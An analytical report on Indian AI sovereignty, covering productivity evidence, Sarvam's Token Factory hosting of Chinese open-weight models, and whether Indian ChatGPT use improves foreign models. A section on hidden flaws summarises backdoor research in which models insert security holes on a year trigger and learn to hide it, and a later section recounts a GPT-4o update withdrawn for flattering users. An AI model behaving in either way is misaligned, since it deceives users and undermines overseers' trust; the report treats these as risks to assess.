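If a public body insists on an Indian model when a better foreign one is available, its users are worse off. Suppose a clinic asks an AI assistant 40 questions a day, and the Indian model gets five more answers in every hundred wrong. The staff then have two extra errors a day to catch. A student learning physics without a good teacher may not catch such errors. A software exporter in Pune competes with firms in Poland and Vietnam that buy the best tools they can find, and its customers won't pay extra for slower work just because it was done with an Indian model.

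How much users lose by relying on domestic models depends on the job. For a phone call in a regional language, the best model may well be Sarvam's, in which case Nilekani and Raghavan would recommend the same purchase. Few people now have to use a worse model, but the loss would become serious if ministries required domestic models without testing them against the alternatives.

Raghavan could reply that some loss of quality is worth accepting as insurance against losing access to foreign models. That is reasonable for the Aadhaar authority, whose failure would affect almost everyone, but much less convincing for the physics student, who can change chatbots in a minute if one disappears.

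### Evidence on output and earnings

Nilekani's case depends on people producing or earning more with AI than they would have without it, not just being happy with it, and the Indian evidence on this is thin.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed about a million conversations from around the world in November 2025. India accounted for 5.8 per cent of use, second only to the United States. CIOL reported that, by the company's estimate, Indian users took about 15 minutes to finish tasks that would normally take 3.8 hours, a fifteenfold gain compared with twelvefold worldwide. But the conversations don't show whether users earned more as a result or had to spend time correcting the answers afterwards. India also ranked only 101st of 116 countries in use per head, and about 45 per cent of the tasks were related to software, so these users were far from typical Indians.

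*AI and Jobs*, a study by the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), surveyed 651 IT firms in ten Indian cities between November 2025 and January 2026 and interviewed industry leaders. Hiring had slowed modestly, mainly at entry level, while demand grew most for the occupations most exposed to AI. Divisions that produced more with the same or fewer staff outnumbered those with falling productivity by 3.5 to 1, according to IANS's *India's IT sector successfully navigates GenAI transition*.

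This is better evidence than Anthropic's because the firms reported on their output, but it is still weak evidence of causation. OpenAI backed the study, the firms assessed themselves, and a count of divisions doesn't show how large the gains were. The researchers would not attribute the slowdown in hiring to AI alone, since the industry had been hiring less since the pandemic.

The largest estimate comes from another supplier, Google. With the India SME Forum, it surveyed 3,249 small and medium-sized businesses and calculated that AI could create more than $490 billion in value for such firms and make them up to 35 per cent more profitable, according to Outlook Business' *AI Could Add Over $490 Bn to India's MSMEs; Here's How*. Both figures are projections, and Google would sell much of the AI.

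The Economic Survey has examples closer to Nilekani's hopes, including agricultural networks that improved logistics and market access for 1.8 million farmers in 12 states, and a pilot in 18 classrooms in the city of Pimpri-Chinchwad, where students became more engaged. The Survey doesn't compare these farmers and classrooms with similar ones that weren't involved. Some of its other examples, such as thermal imaging for breast cancer, don't involve ChatGPT or its rivals.

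Randomised experiments give stronger evidence because researchers choose at random who receives the AI and then compare the two groups. Two recent experiments support different conclusions, and neither provides direct evidence about India.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant improved performance at every level of education, and the less educated gained much more. Differences in education still affected how well people did in a later exercise without AI, so the assistant had not made them equally skilled.

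In the other experiment, researchers tracked the revenues and profits of small-business owners in Kenya after giving some of them an adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no detectable effect on average. But revenues and profits rose by 15 per cent among high performers and fell by nearly 10 per cent among owners who were already struggling, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The struggling owners had followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to reject it.

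The difference in tasks probably explains the difference in results. Cruces and colleagues set a defined problem, while the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow, as an Indian farmer would. GPT-4 is also old now, and a newer model might give better advice. Even so, the Kenyan result gives reason to doubt that access alone will raise incomes. It is also a reason not to use a weaker model out of patriotism, because the people least able to recognise a bad answer would suffer most from it.

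There is encouraging evidence of a benefit for Indian software firms, but hardly any for farmers, clinics and shopkeepers, the people Nilekani most wants to help.

### Prices, access and the freedom to switch

Nilekani's own co-author, Tanuj Bhojwani, has a strong objection to relying on foreign models. He expects prices to rise, and he pointed out that the large technology companies bundle AI with their cloud services, so "you get locked to pay for both", as quoted in an Outlook Business article carried by Magzter. A hospital that keeps its records on the same company's cloud may have to move them if it stops using the model.

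Suppliers and their governments can also reverse today's open access. On 3 December 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, told a conference in New Delhi that he wanted democratic countries to remain among the leaders in AI, "even if that sometimes means export controls". Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026) reported the remark from a panel on digital sovereignty. It is unlikely to have reassured Indians who had lost access to Anthropic's models in June.

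Other speakers on the panel gave the usual reply, that countries should keep the ability to switch suppliers. Kishore Balaji of IBM defined sovereignty as control and choice for customers and governments, and said that a fully sovereign stack "may not be possible or even necessary". Linda Griffin of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wanted governments to weigh the cost of switching. IBM could profit from selling India the parts that India doesn't build itself, but the advice is still sensible.

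A buyer can prepare in advance to make switching suppliers easier. Its engineers can put a layer of their own software between the applications and the models, so they can change suppliers without rebuilding every application. They can keep the organisation's records outside the supplier's systems, along with a set of test questions for judging a replacement. They can also send a small part of the daily work to a second supplier to check that it can do the job. Switching still takes effort, because instructions that suit one model may work badly with another, and a clinic would have to repeat its safety checks.

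Dividing work among several suppliers protects a buyer well against one company raising its prices, since its rivals will want the business, but much less against a government. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, so a single order from Washington could cut off a bank that used all three. To guard against that, the bank would need a supplier the order couldn't reach, or a model running on its own machines.

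Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, accepts that India doesn't need to win the race to build models, but wants a country that "cannot be switched off". Nilekani's approach can meet that condition only if India is already running an alternative when an order cuts off its access to foreign models.

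## The case for running foreign open models in India

The cheapest way to prepare such an alternative is to download an open-weight model and run it on machines in India. Sarvam now sells this as a service called Token Factory, which it announced in a blog post and opened to developers and businesses on 17 November 2026, the day of Raghavan's keynote. People were arguing about it within days, because most of the models on offer are Chinese and the Indian government had subsidised the training of Sarvam's own models.

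### From launch to government statement

At its developer conference in July, Sarvam announced a service that would run leading models on Indian servers, and Raghavan spoke of "token sovereignty", Kanchwala reported. He meant that more of the AI computing that Indians use should happen on machines in India. An early version of the service offered GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Gemma 4, from Google, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Source Models*.

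The November launch attracted far more attention. On 19 November a Bloomberg story, published in Business Standard as *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), described many online comments questioning the company's mission. Sarvam had been the best-known advocate of Indian independence in AI, and it was now selling access to DeepSeek. The models' Chinese origin also mattered because India has treated Chinese software as a security risk since 2020, when it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps after a deadly border clash.

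Both founders responded in the Bloomberg interview. "We haven't changed our motto", Kumar said, adding that Sarvam would go on building models for India. He also gave a commercial reason for the service, saying that training models takes a lot of capital and selling tokens brings in money. Raghavan said the chips behind it were "entirely funded by private money". Kumar later wrote on X that Sarvam had used subsidised GPUs to train its 105-billion-parameter model from scratch, but runs the open-weight models "on GPUs we have privately procured, without any government support".

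On 25 November, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, told reporters that the government saw no misuse of IndiaAI Mission support by Sarvam, according to an ANI story in Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). He said the support was for building Indian models and would continue while Sarvam worked on the trillion-parameter one. He saw nothing odd in Sarvam also offering a commercial service, since "AI companies also require a revenue model". He added that several other start-ups had come to the ministry with similar offerings, and that government departments were using services of this kind.

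### What is in the catalogue

Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists seven models. The prices below, in US dollars per million tokens, come from *Sarvam.ai*, LiteLLM's guide for programmers who use its software to connect applications to models. The guide gives no prices for two of the seven.

| Model | Developer | Country | Price of input | Price of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | India | $0.11 | $0.27 |
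| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | $0.15 | $0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | – | – |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | China | $1.34 | $4.15 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | China | $0.14 | $0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | United States | $0.37 | $0.96 |

Five of these seven are Chinese. Bloomberg named DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as the Chinese suppliers, while ANI also named Alibaba. ANI appears to be right, because Sarvam AI's price list includes Alibaba's Qwen family among the models that Token Factory runs. The price list also has a model called Clef and Google's EmbeddingGemma, which converts text into numbers for searches and doesn't write answers.

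Sarvam's own model is the cheapest in the table, but it accepts only text, up to about 128,000 tokens at once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also accepts images and can take in a million tokens, enough for several long books.

### How the service works

Suppose an Indian insurer wants a program that answers policyholders' questions. Its developer writes the program to send each question to Sarvam's application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests between programs. Sarvam uses the same format as OpenAI, so a developer whose program uses OpenAI's models can switch it to Sarvam's API by changing the address, the access key and the model name. Moving from DeepSeek to Sarvam 105B requires changing only the model name, though the developer would still have to check that the answers were as good.

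Software that Sarvam calls the control plane sends each request to GPUs with room for it and brings more GPUs into use when demand rises. The model then processes the request in two stages.

In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt, which is usually much longer than the customer's question because it also contains the insurer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and perhaps the text of the policy. The GPUs can process all these tokens together. For each token, they compute a set of intermediate numbers that the model uses to generate the answer.

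The second stage, decode, produces the answer. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. A 200-token answer therefore takes about 200 runs, one after another, which is the main reason hosts charge more for output than for input.

Much of the reading is repetitive. If a thousand policyholders ask questions in an afternoon, all their prompts open with the same instructions. The intermediate numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the GPUs can compute them once for the shared opening and cache them for reuse. The saving stops at the first difference between two prompts, so a developer who puts the customer's name in the first line loses nearly all of it.

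Sarvam AI charges Sarvam 105B customers ₹10 per million input tokens, ₹0.25 per million if the input is already in the cache, and ₹25 per million output tokens. Suppose each of the insurer's thousand prompts has 3,000 tokens, of which 2,500 are in the cache, and each answer has 200. The afternoon's work would cost about ₹10.60, compared with ₹35 without the cache. These introductory prices run to the end of 2026. Another version of Sarvam AI's price list gives ₹15, ₹5 and ₹60, which are presumably the normal rates. At those rates, the same work would cost ₹32.

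The host's profit depends on how many tokens it gets from each chip. Nvidia engineers helped Sarvam rewrite the software that runs its 30-billion-parameter model. The new software and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips together made the model run four times as fast as it first had on H100s. According to Dhruvaraj, Sarvam had about 2,000 Blackwell chips in August and wanted 10,000.

### Keeping the data and the fee in India

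A developer that publishes its weights can't see how people use their copies. If the insurer used DeepSeek's own service, its customers' questions would go to DeepSeek. When it uses the same model through Token Factory, the questions go to a data centre in India, and DeepSeek receives neither the questions nor any payment. Krishnan said the government itself uses open-weight models because "the data does not leak out of the country".

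Raghavan made the same point in economic terms. He told Bloomberg that without local hosting, Indians would pay for tokens and then "double-pay with their own data". He had raised this complaint about data in his keynote, and Token Factory addresses it.

The questions still go to a company. Kumar has said that an AI company must use feedback from its users to improve its models, and Sarvam would learn a lot from seeing what Indian insurers ask DeepSeek. An insurer that doesn't want a supplier to train on its customers' words should therefore want its contract with Sarvam to ban this, as it would with OpenAI. An Indian court could at least enforce the contract against a company in Bengaluru. An organisation that trusts no supplier can download the weights and buy its own GPUs, which is expensive unless it has enough work to keep them busy.

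Sarvam said in a blog post cited by Bloomberg that it was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At the listed input price of 15 cents per million tokens, that would bring in about $67,500 a day, or nearly $25 million a year, roughly five times what the company earned in the 2026 financial year. This estimate is crude because cached tokens cost less, output tokens cost more, big customers may get discounts, and some of the traffic could come from Sarvam's own products. But it suggests that selling access to a Chinese model could soon become one of Sarvam's largest businesses, if it isn't already.

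Kumar says India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. If "a few" means three, Sarvam's DeepSeek traffic alone is 15 per cent of the total.

Sarvam can't charge much for this, because anyone with suitable chips can offer the same model. Doubleword, another hosting company, lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in *Models & Pricing* at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, within a cent of Sarvam's prices. It charges about half as much if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. This is very good for Indian buyers, who can change hosts without changing models. It is also an example of the falling prices that Nilekani predicted, and it makes it harder for Kumar to pay for training out of token sales, as he plans to. Part of each fee still leaves India to pay for Nvidia's chips.

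India also gains some skill from hosting these models. In March Raghavan named running large systems as one of the country's weaknesses, and a company that handles hundreds of billions of tokens a day gets a lot of practice at it. The company can use the same chips, cache and billing system for its own models. But its engineers don't learn from hosting DeepSeek how DeepSeek chose its training data or why an earlier training run failed.

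### Public support for a seller of rival models

Critics of Sarvam asked whether a company that takes public money to build Indian models should be making money from Chinese ones. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider the question legitimate and write that a company with public support "must remain accountable for the technological capabilities it was expected to develop". But they put more of the blame on government policy, and they count the business of running models among the things a healthy AI industry needs.

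Sarvam's reply about privately bought GPUs addresses the narrow charge that it diverted subsidised machines to commercial use. If the two sets of chips are separate, as both founders say, it didn't divert any. But nobody outside the company seems to have checked. Krishnan's finding was "based on what Sarvam has told us" and on people's experience of the service, not on an audit. The ministry could settle the matter by publishing the usage records for the subsidised GPUs.

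The separation of the chips matters less than it sounds, because if the government pays for training, Sarvam can spend more of its investors' money on chips for Token Factory. That is true of any subsidy to a company with more than one product, and governments usually accept it as long as they get what they paid for. Here the government paid for models. Sarvam has delivered the 105-billion-parameter one, and Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that it released an improved version around the time of the dispute. The trillion-parameter model is due by the end of January 2027, on the schedule Kumar gave in July. If Sarvam delivers it and it is good, few people will mind that the company was also hosting DeepSeek.

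Hosting foreign models could also weaken a company's incentive to train its own, because it earns money from whichever model its customers prefer, whoever trained it. Suppose that in 2028 Sarvam has to choose between spending $100 million on another training run and spending it on GPUs to serve the latest Chinese release. The GPUs would start earning money at once, while the training run might fail. Krutrim has already switched from building models to renting out computing power. Government support ought to encourage Sarvam to keep training, but only if the ministry makes the next round of support conditional on new models and enforces that condition.

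### Waiting for the next Chinese release

A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does later. If DeepSeek closed tomorrow, an Indian host could still run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but would not get its successor. Sarvam's catalogue shows how quickly that would matter. The early version of its service had GLM-5.2, and by November customers were getting GLM 5.3. A host that stopped receiving new weights would have a respectable product for some months, but then its customers would start to notice better models elsewhere.

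Chinese companies publish their weights because doing so wins users abroad who might be wary of sending data to China and puts pressure on American rivals' prices. A company that caught up with those rivals might prefer to keep its best model private, and the Chinese government might prefer that too. Indian engineers could keep the last published version useful for many jobs by training it on new text, but they would be improving an ageing model while the leading companies built new ones.

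The supply may also depend on the United States. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers, which gives the second model much of the first one's ability at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all have models in Token Factory.

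Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. In the same article, an American official said that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

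If the American official is right, the Chinese models used in India are partly copied from American ones, and their successors will be weaker if OpenAI and Anthropic stop the copying. An Indian company that relies on Chinese weights for protection against Washington would then be less protected than it thinks, at least for future models. If the other two sources are right, stopping the copying would set the Chinese laboratories back only modestly. The accusation doesn't affect whether the weights are safe to run, but it could make them harder to sell to American customers, who may not want a product whose origins their government disputes.

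### Hidden flaws and bias

A model only turns one set of tokens into another and cannot send data to China by itself, so some of the worry about Chinese models rests on a misunderstanding of what weights can do. If the software around the model only passes questions in and answers out, running the model in India keeps the questions in India.

This is less reassuring when a business turns the model into an agent, because other software then acts on what the model writes by searching the web, sending email or running code. A model that had learned to put customer records into web addresses could leak them as soon as it was allowed to open web pages. The host can prevent this by limiting which sites and tools the agent may use, whichever country the model comes from.

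A planted flaw, or backdoor, is harder to guard against. A developer can train a model to behave well until it meets a particular trigger. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The usual methods of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and one of them taught the models to hide it better. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, but it was testing its own models and accused no one.

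A buyer can't rule out such a flaw by reading the weights, because nobody yet knows how to interpret billions of parameters well enough to find one. Testing reveals it only if someone happens to try the trigger, and further training in India might not remove it. Bloomberg's and ANI's reports on Token Factory mention no backdoor in any of the models it runs, and a Chinese company caught planting one would quickly lose its foreign users. The risk is probably small for the insurer's question-and-answer service, but even a small chance of a deliberate security hole is a good reason to use a different model for writing power grid code.

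Bias is much more likely and much easier to find. China's 2023 rules require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and the weights that Chinese developers publish may reflect the censorship they must comply with at home. An Indian student who asks such a model about Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims, could get the Chinese government's account of the border or a refusal to discuss it, though the bias would hardly affect a program that sorts invoices. Whoever hosts the model can test for bias with a few hundred questions on politically sensitive subjects and correct some of it with further training.

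The same doubts apply in principle to Gemma, which comes from an American company, and even more to ChatGPT, whose weights outsiders can't examine or retrain. Indian users of closed American models have decided to trust the supplier. Users of open Chinese models also have to trust the developer to some extent, but they can choose the host, limit the tools and run any tests they like.

The government's policy on foreign models seems to depend on the type of work. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November that the government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid advanced foreign ones. On 25 November, Krishnan defended the use of open-weight models in ordinary government work. The two positions are consistent if officials care about where the model came from in a missile programme, but only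 about where the data goes in a pensions office. Officials will need to make that distinction clear, because under a carelessly written rule a Chinese model on Indian chips could count as either foreign or local. Sarvam has a particular stake in the wording because it agreed in October to help bring AI into the armed forces.

### Whether Sarvam contradicted the speech

Raghavan's company began advertising a catalogue of foreign models on the same day that he warned against "importing intelligence". Whether the two conflict depends on what he means by "sovereign" AI, a word he and his company have used in different ways.

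When Raghavan spoke of token sovereignty in July, he used "sovereignty" to refer to where models run. Token Factory is what he was describing, so he can't fairly be accused of abandoning that goal.

Kumar's definition was about control within the user's own perimeter. Token Factory's customers don't quite have that, because the model runs inside Sarvam's perimeter, and Sarvam decides which versions to keep and what to charge. Raghavan complained in the keynote about "renting the stack", but Token Factory's customers are also renting it, though from an Indian company.

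Running foreign models conflicts most plainly with Sarvam's advertising. On its home page, Sarvam AI promises AI "developed and operated entirely in India" and calls the part of its platform that runs the models a "token factory". Most of the models in Token Factory were operated in India but developed in China. A purchasing officer who took the home page literally could end up buying a foreign model, so Sarvam should state the country of origin beside every model it sells.

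Sovereignty in the full sense this debate began with also includes the ability to build a model. Hosting DeepSeek doesn't give India that ability, and Raghavan hasn't claimed that it does. His position is consistent if Sarvam sells foreign models while it learns to make better ones, but the keynote, as reported, didn't hint at this. He told listeners that using foreign AI "is not a good thing", yet Sarvam's 450 billion tokens a day are evidence that he considers some foreign AI acceptable if it runs on the right machines. Had he said so in the keynote, he would have had to explain why India needs to train its own models when it can host other people's, which is harder to argue than the case against ChatGPT.

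## Does Indian use of ChatGPT improve foreign models?

Raghavan is partly right that foreign models improve by training on Indian queries and so attract more use. OpenAI's terms let it train on most of what Indians type into personal accounts, and feedback from users can improve a product. But conversations from one more country probably improve a model little on most subjects, and no published study seems to have measured the effect of Indian conversations.

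### Users, messages and money

Raghavan's premise that India is ChatGPT's largest user is correct by number of users. Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, told The Economic Times that India now has more weekly users than any other country and twice as many as it had in January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). India was still OpenAI's second-largest market in June, when the company hired Singh from Uber, according to Constantin's *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director* (2026).

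Singh gave no total. On 18 February, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly users in India. If the January figure was close to that, there are now about 200 million. That would be compatible with Sensor Tower's 330 million monthly users, since a monthly count includes people who open the app only occasionally.

These figures count a student who sends one message a week the same as a programmer who sends 500. Messages matter more for training, but OpenAI's Indian figures do not rank countries by messages. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), which covers only personal accounts, reports that people aged 18 to 24 send just under half of the country's messages and those aged 18 to 34 send about 80 per cent. Roughly 35 per cent of messages concern work, against 30 per cent worldwide. Indians ask about coding at nearly three times the global median rate and about education at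 nearly twice. They used every OpenAI tool measured more than the median except Voice Mode, although Raghavan, Nilekani and OpenAI all expect voice to bring in the next users.

Most Indian users also seem to write mainly in English. The leading languages on ChatGPT after English are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Hindi would almost certainly be on that list if most users in India, one of the two largest markets, wrote in it. OpenAI counts each user under the language they write in most often, so the figures leave out occasional Hindi and may count some mixed Hindi and English as English. Still, OpenAI is probably getting less Indian-language text than its number of Indian users suggests.

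India accounted for 16 per cent of the world's downloads of generative AI apps in 2025, up from 10 per cent in 2023, but less than 1 per cent of in-app spending, according to Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026). India had 13.7 per cent of all installations of the ChatGPT app and the United States had 10.3 per cent, yet Americans supplied over 38 per cent of the app's revenue, according to Mathrubhumi's *India tops in ChatGPT installs*.

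### The free year

Indians pay so little that one might suspect OpenAI wants their data. In August 2025 it introduced a cheap plan called ChatGPT Go. From 4 November it gave a free year of Go, with higher limits, larger uploads and a longer memory, to Indians who signed up during a promotion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Offers Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Access in India Starting November 4*. Google made a similar offer through the telecom company Jio. Perplexity, an American AI search company, had already offered a free year of its $200 Pro plan to the 360 million customers of Jio's rival Airtel.

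The free year gave OpenAI no new right to train on conversations, because its terms already allowed that for people on the ordinary free plan. But OpenAI could gain more and longer conversations, and users with a ChatGPT habit that Google would find hard to break. It could also gain an audience for advertising, which can make Indian users valuable even if OpenAI never trains on their conversations. Gupta (2026), in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*, reported in August that advertisements were due to reach India's Free and Go users. OpenAI said that advertisers would not see anyone's chats and that no ads would appear beside sensitive topics such as health and politics.

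The first free subscriptions reached the one-year mark on 4 November 2026 (Business Today, *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon*, 2026). Go then renews at ₹399 a month unless the subscriber cancels (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026). It is too early to know how many will pay. Singh called turning users into subscribers a challenge, and OpenAI has been offering discounts to keep some subscribers. People who try to cancel, complain about the price and name Gemini as their alternative may get three months at ₹99 a month (Kanchwala, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, 2026).

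Perplexity's offer ended earlier. Its downloads in India then plunged, but use held up and revenue rose, according to Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026). The fall in downloads is a problem for the last step of Raghavan's loop, in which better models bring more use. Indian use of AI grew while the models were improving and companies were giving them away, and the published figures can't separate the two effects. OpenAI's finding that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after joining can't separate them either, because the increase might reflect habit as much as quality.

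### What happens to one Hindi question

Suppose a woman near Lucknow uses her personal ChatGPT account to ask, in Hindi, why the leaves of her family's wheat are turning yellow. Her phone encrypts the question and sends it to OpenAI's servers, where a model writes the answer. Under OpenAI's policies at the end of 2025, the company could process and store her conversation in the United States or elsewhere, and she could not choose India as the location. The conversation stayed in her history until she deleted it. OpenAI then normally erased it within 30 days, unless it had a legal or security reason to keep it.

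OpenAI could also use the conversation to train later models unless she had switched off "Improve the model for everyone" under data controls in the settings. Switching it off covered new conversations but could not remove anything from a model that OpenAI had already trained. She could also use a temporary chat, which OpenAI kept out of training and deleted after 30 days. If she pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, however, OpenAI could train on that whole conversation even if she had switched training off. The same rules applied if she paid for Go, Plus or Pro.

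Few people change a setting they have never heard of, so the default largely determines how much data a company gets. King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six large American developers in 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic had only recently joined them. In August 2025, it asked consumer users to choose whether it could train on their chats, with the switch preset to yes, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Anthropic advertises its caution, so it probably would not have risked annoying its customers unless it thought the data had value.

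OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. That would cover the same woman's question if she asked it through a bank's app that runs on OpenAI's API, or through a ChatGPT Edu account from her university. *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that the company has provided more than 100,000 Edu licences to institutions such as the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad. Those accounts are outside Raghavan's loop, as would be the work of hundreds of thousands of Tata group IT staff under the group's plan to give them ChatGPT Enterprise. But millions of Indian students have personal accounts, which are part of the loop unless they opt out.

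Since 2025, OpenAI has also let eligible business customers store their data in India. It has agreed to be the first customer of a Tata data-centre business, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity, so that its most advanced models can run there too. *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock already handles some requests to OpenAI's models within India. Raghavan's statement that the data leaves the country is therefore fair for most personal accounts, but not for a bank that has paid for storage and processing in India.

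### What a conversation can teach a model

The question about the wheat shows a developer that people ask about crop disease in Hindi, what words they use, and perhaps that they type Hindi in Roman letters. If the woman replies that the answer is wrong because the leaves have stripes of yellow powder, she also supplies a correction. The developer could then pay an agronomist to write a good answer about yellow rust, a fungal disease, and train the next model on it. Her question doesn't contain a cure, so that knowledge would come from the agronomist or from farming manuals in the model's pre-training data.

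Real questions are useful because developers are bad at guessing what people will ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2022) showed that a small number of them can improve a model substantially. OpenAI collected questions and requests (prompts), mostly from people trying out its models, and hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the models' attempts. The first stage of training used about 13,000 prompts, and the ranking stage used about 33,000. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

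That result supports Raghavan's claim that companies gain from seeing what people ask, but it suggests that the gain shrinks quickly. OpenAI's economists counted 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 each. If 200 million Indians write at that rate, they send about 5 billion messages a week. At 30 tokens a message, that would come to about 8 trillion tokens a year, half as much text as Sarvam used to pre-train its smaller model. But much of that text would repeat the same homework questions, and the ten-thousandth request to explain photosynthesis would add almost nothing to the first hundred.

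Companies can also improve their models greatly without using people's conversations. In January 2025 DeepSeek described an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during this training. Developers can create such problems most easily in coding and mathematics, two subjects for which Indians use ChatGPT heavily.

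Real conversations in Indian languages could teach a model spellings, slang and mixtures of languages that are rare elsewhere, because Hindi makes up a small fraction of 1 per cent of the text on the web, and Santali or Bhojpuri far less. Singh has said OpenAI is focusing on Hindi and regional languages, and its applications chief, Vijaye Raji, said in October that it was building Hindi voices, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026).

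Even here, chats aren't the only source. In 2025, OpenAI had 261 experts write 2,278 questions in 12 languages to test how well its models knew Indian languages and culture. A company can commission training data in the same way. Commissioned recordings come with accurate transcripts and known dialects, unlike users' voice messages. But paying people to record every dialect is expensive, and millions of users supply speech for free. Any advantage foreign companies gain from Indian use is probably in everyday speech and mixed language, which is also the market Sarvam is trying to win.

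### Evidence that feedback works

Bordoloi has called India "a huge nation to gather data, refine models and to test AI". This view is common, but evidence for it has to come from experiments elsewhere.

The clearest success is in programming. Cursor, a program for writing code, suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In September 2025 its makers reported that they had trained the model on these reactions. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. This is the loop Raghavan describes, and here it works. It works so well because the feedback is immediate and usually informative, since a programmer who accepts a line of code has judged it. Other feedback is harder to interpret. For example, a farmer may close an app because he is satisfied, because he is bored or because his phone has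 run out of battery.

Ordinary chats gave weaker results. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi searched two public collections of conversations for replies in which people objected to an answer or asked for something else. Training on the content of those replies improved a model's answers to short questions, but not to longer, more complex ones. The feedback was also less useful when the person's first question had been unclear. Jin and colleagues got better results in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). They had a model rewrite poor answers using the user's next message, then trained on the improved versions, which made the model better at following instructions and adapting to individuals.

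Feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People often rate an answer highly because it pleases them, so having more ratings doesn't automatically give a company a better model.

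None of this work isolates the effect of Indian conversations. A company could measure it by training two copies of a model, one with Indian conversations and one with the same number from elsewhere, and testing both on Hindi questions, Indian tasks and other subjects. OpenAI has the data to run that comparison but has not published one. The most likely result is a noticeable difference in Indian languages and hardly any in chemistry.

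If so, the loop matters less for OpenAI's worldwide lead than for competition within India. On the estimate above, ChatGPT would receive more than 700 million Indian messages a day. Sarvam reported two million conversations a day in June. Even if callers sent ten messages in each, OpenAI would have nearly 40 times as many chances to learn what Indians want and where its answers fail. OpenAI's gain doesn't hurt the woman with the wheat, who may well get a better answer next year. But it makes competing harder for an Indian company that has to improve with far less feedback, and this is a more convincing complaint than the one about data leaving the country.

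### What the data protection law covers

India's main privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, would give users more say over training, but it is coming into force slowly. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025, and the sections that create a Data Protection Board applied at once. Those on consent managers, firms through which people can give and withdraw permission, were to follow after a year. Companies' main duties come after 18 months, in May 2027. Until then, older rules from 2011 protect a narrower group of sensitive data, such as passwords, health records and financial details.

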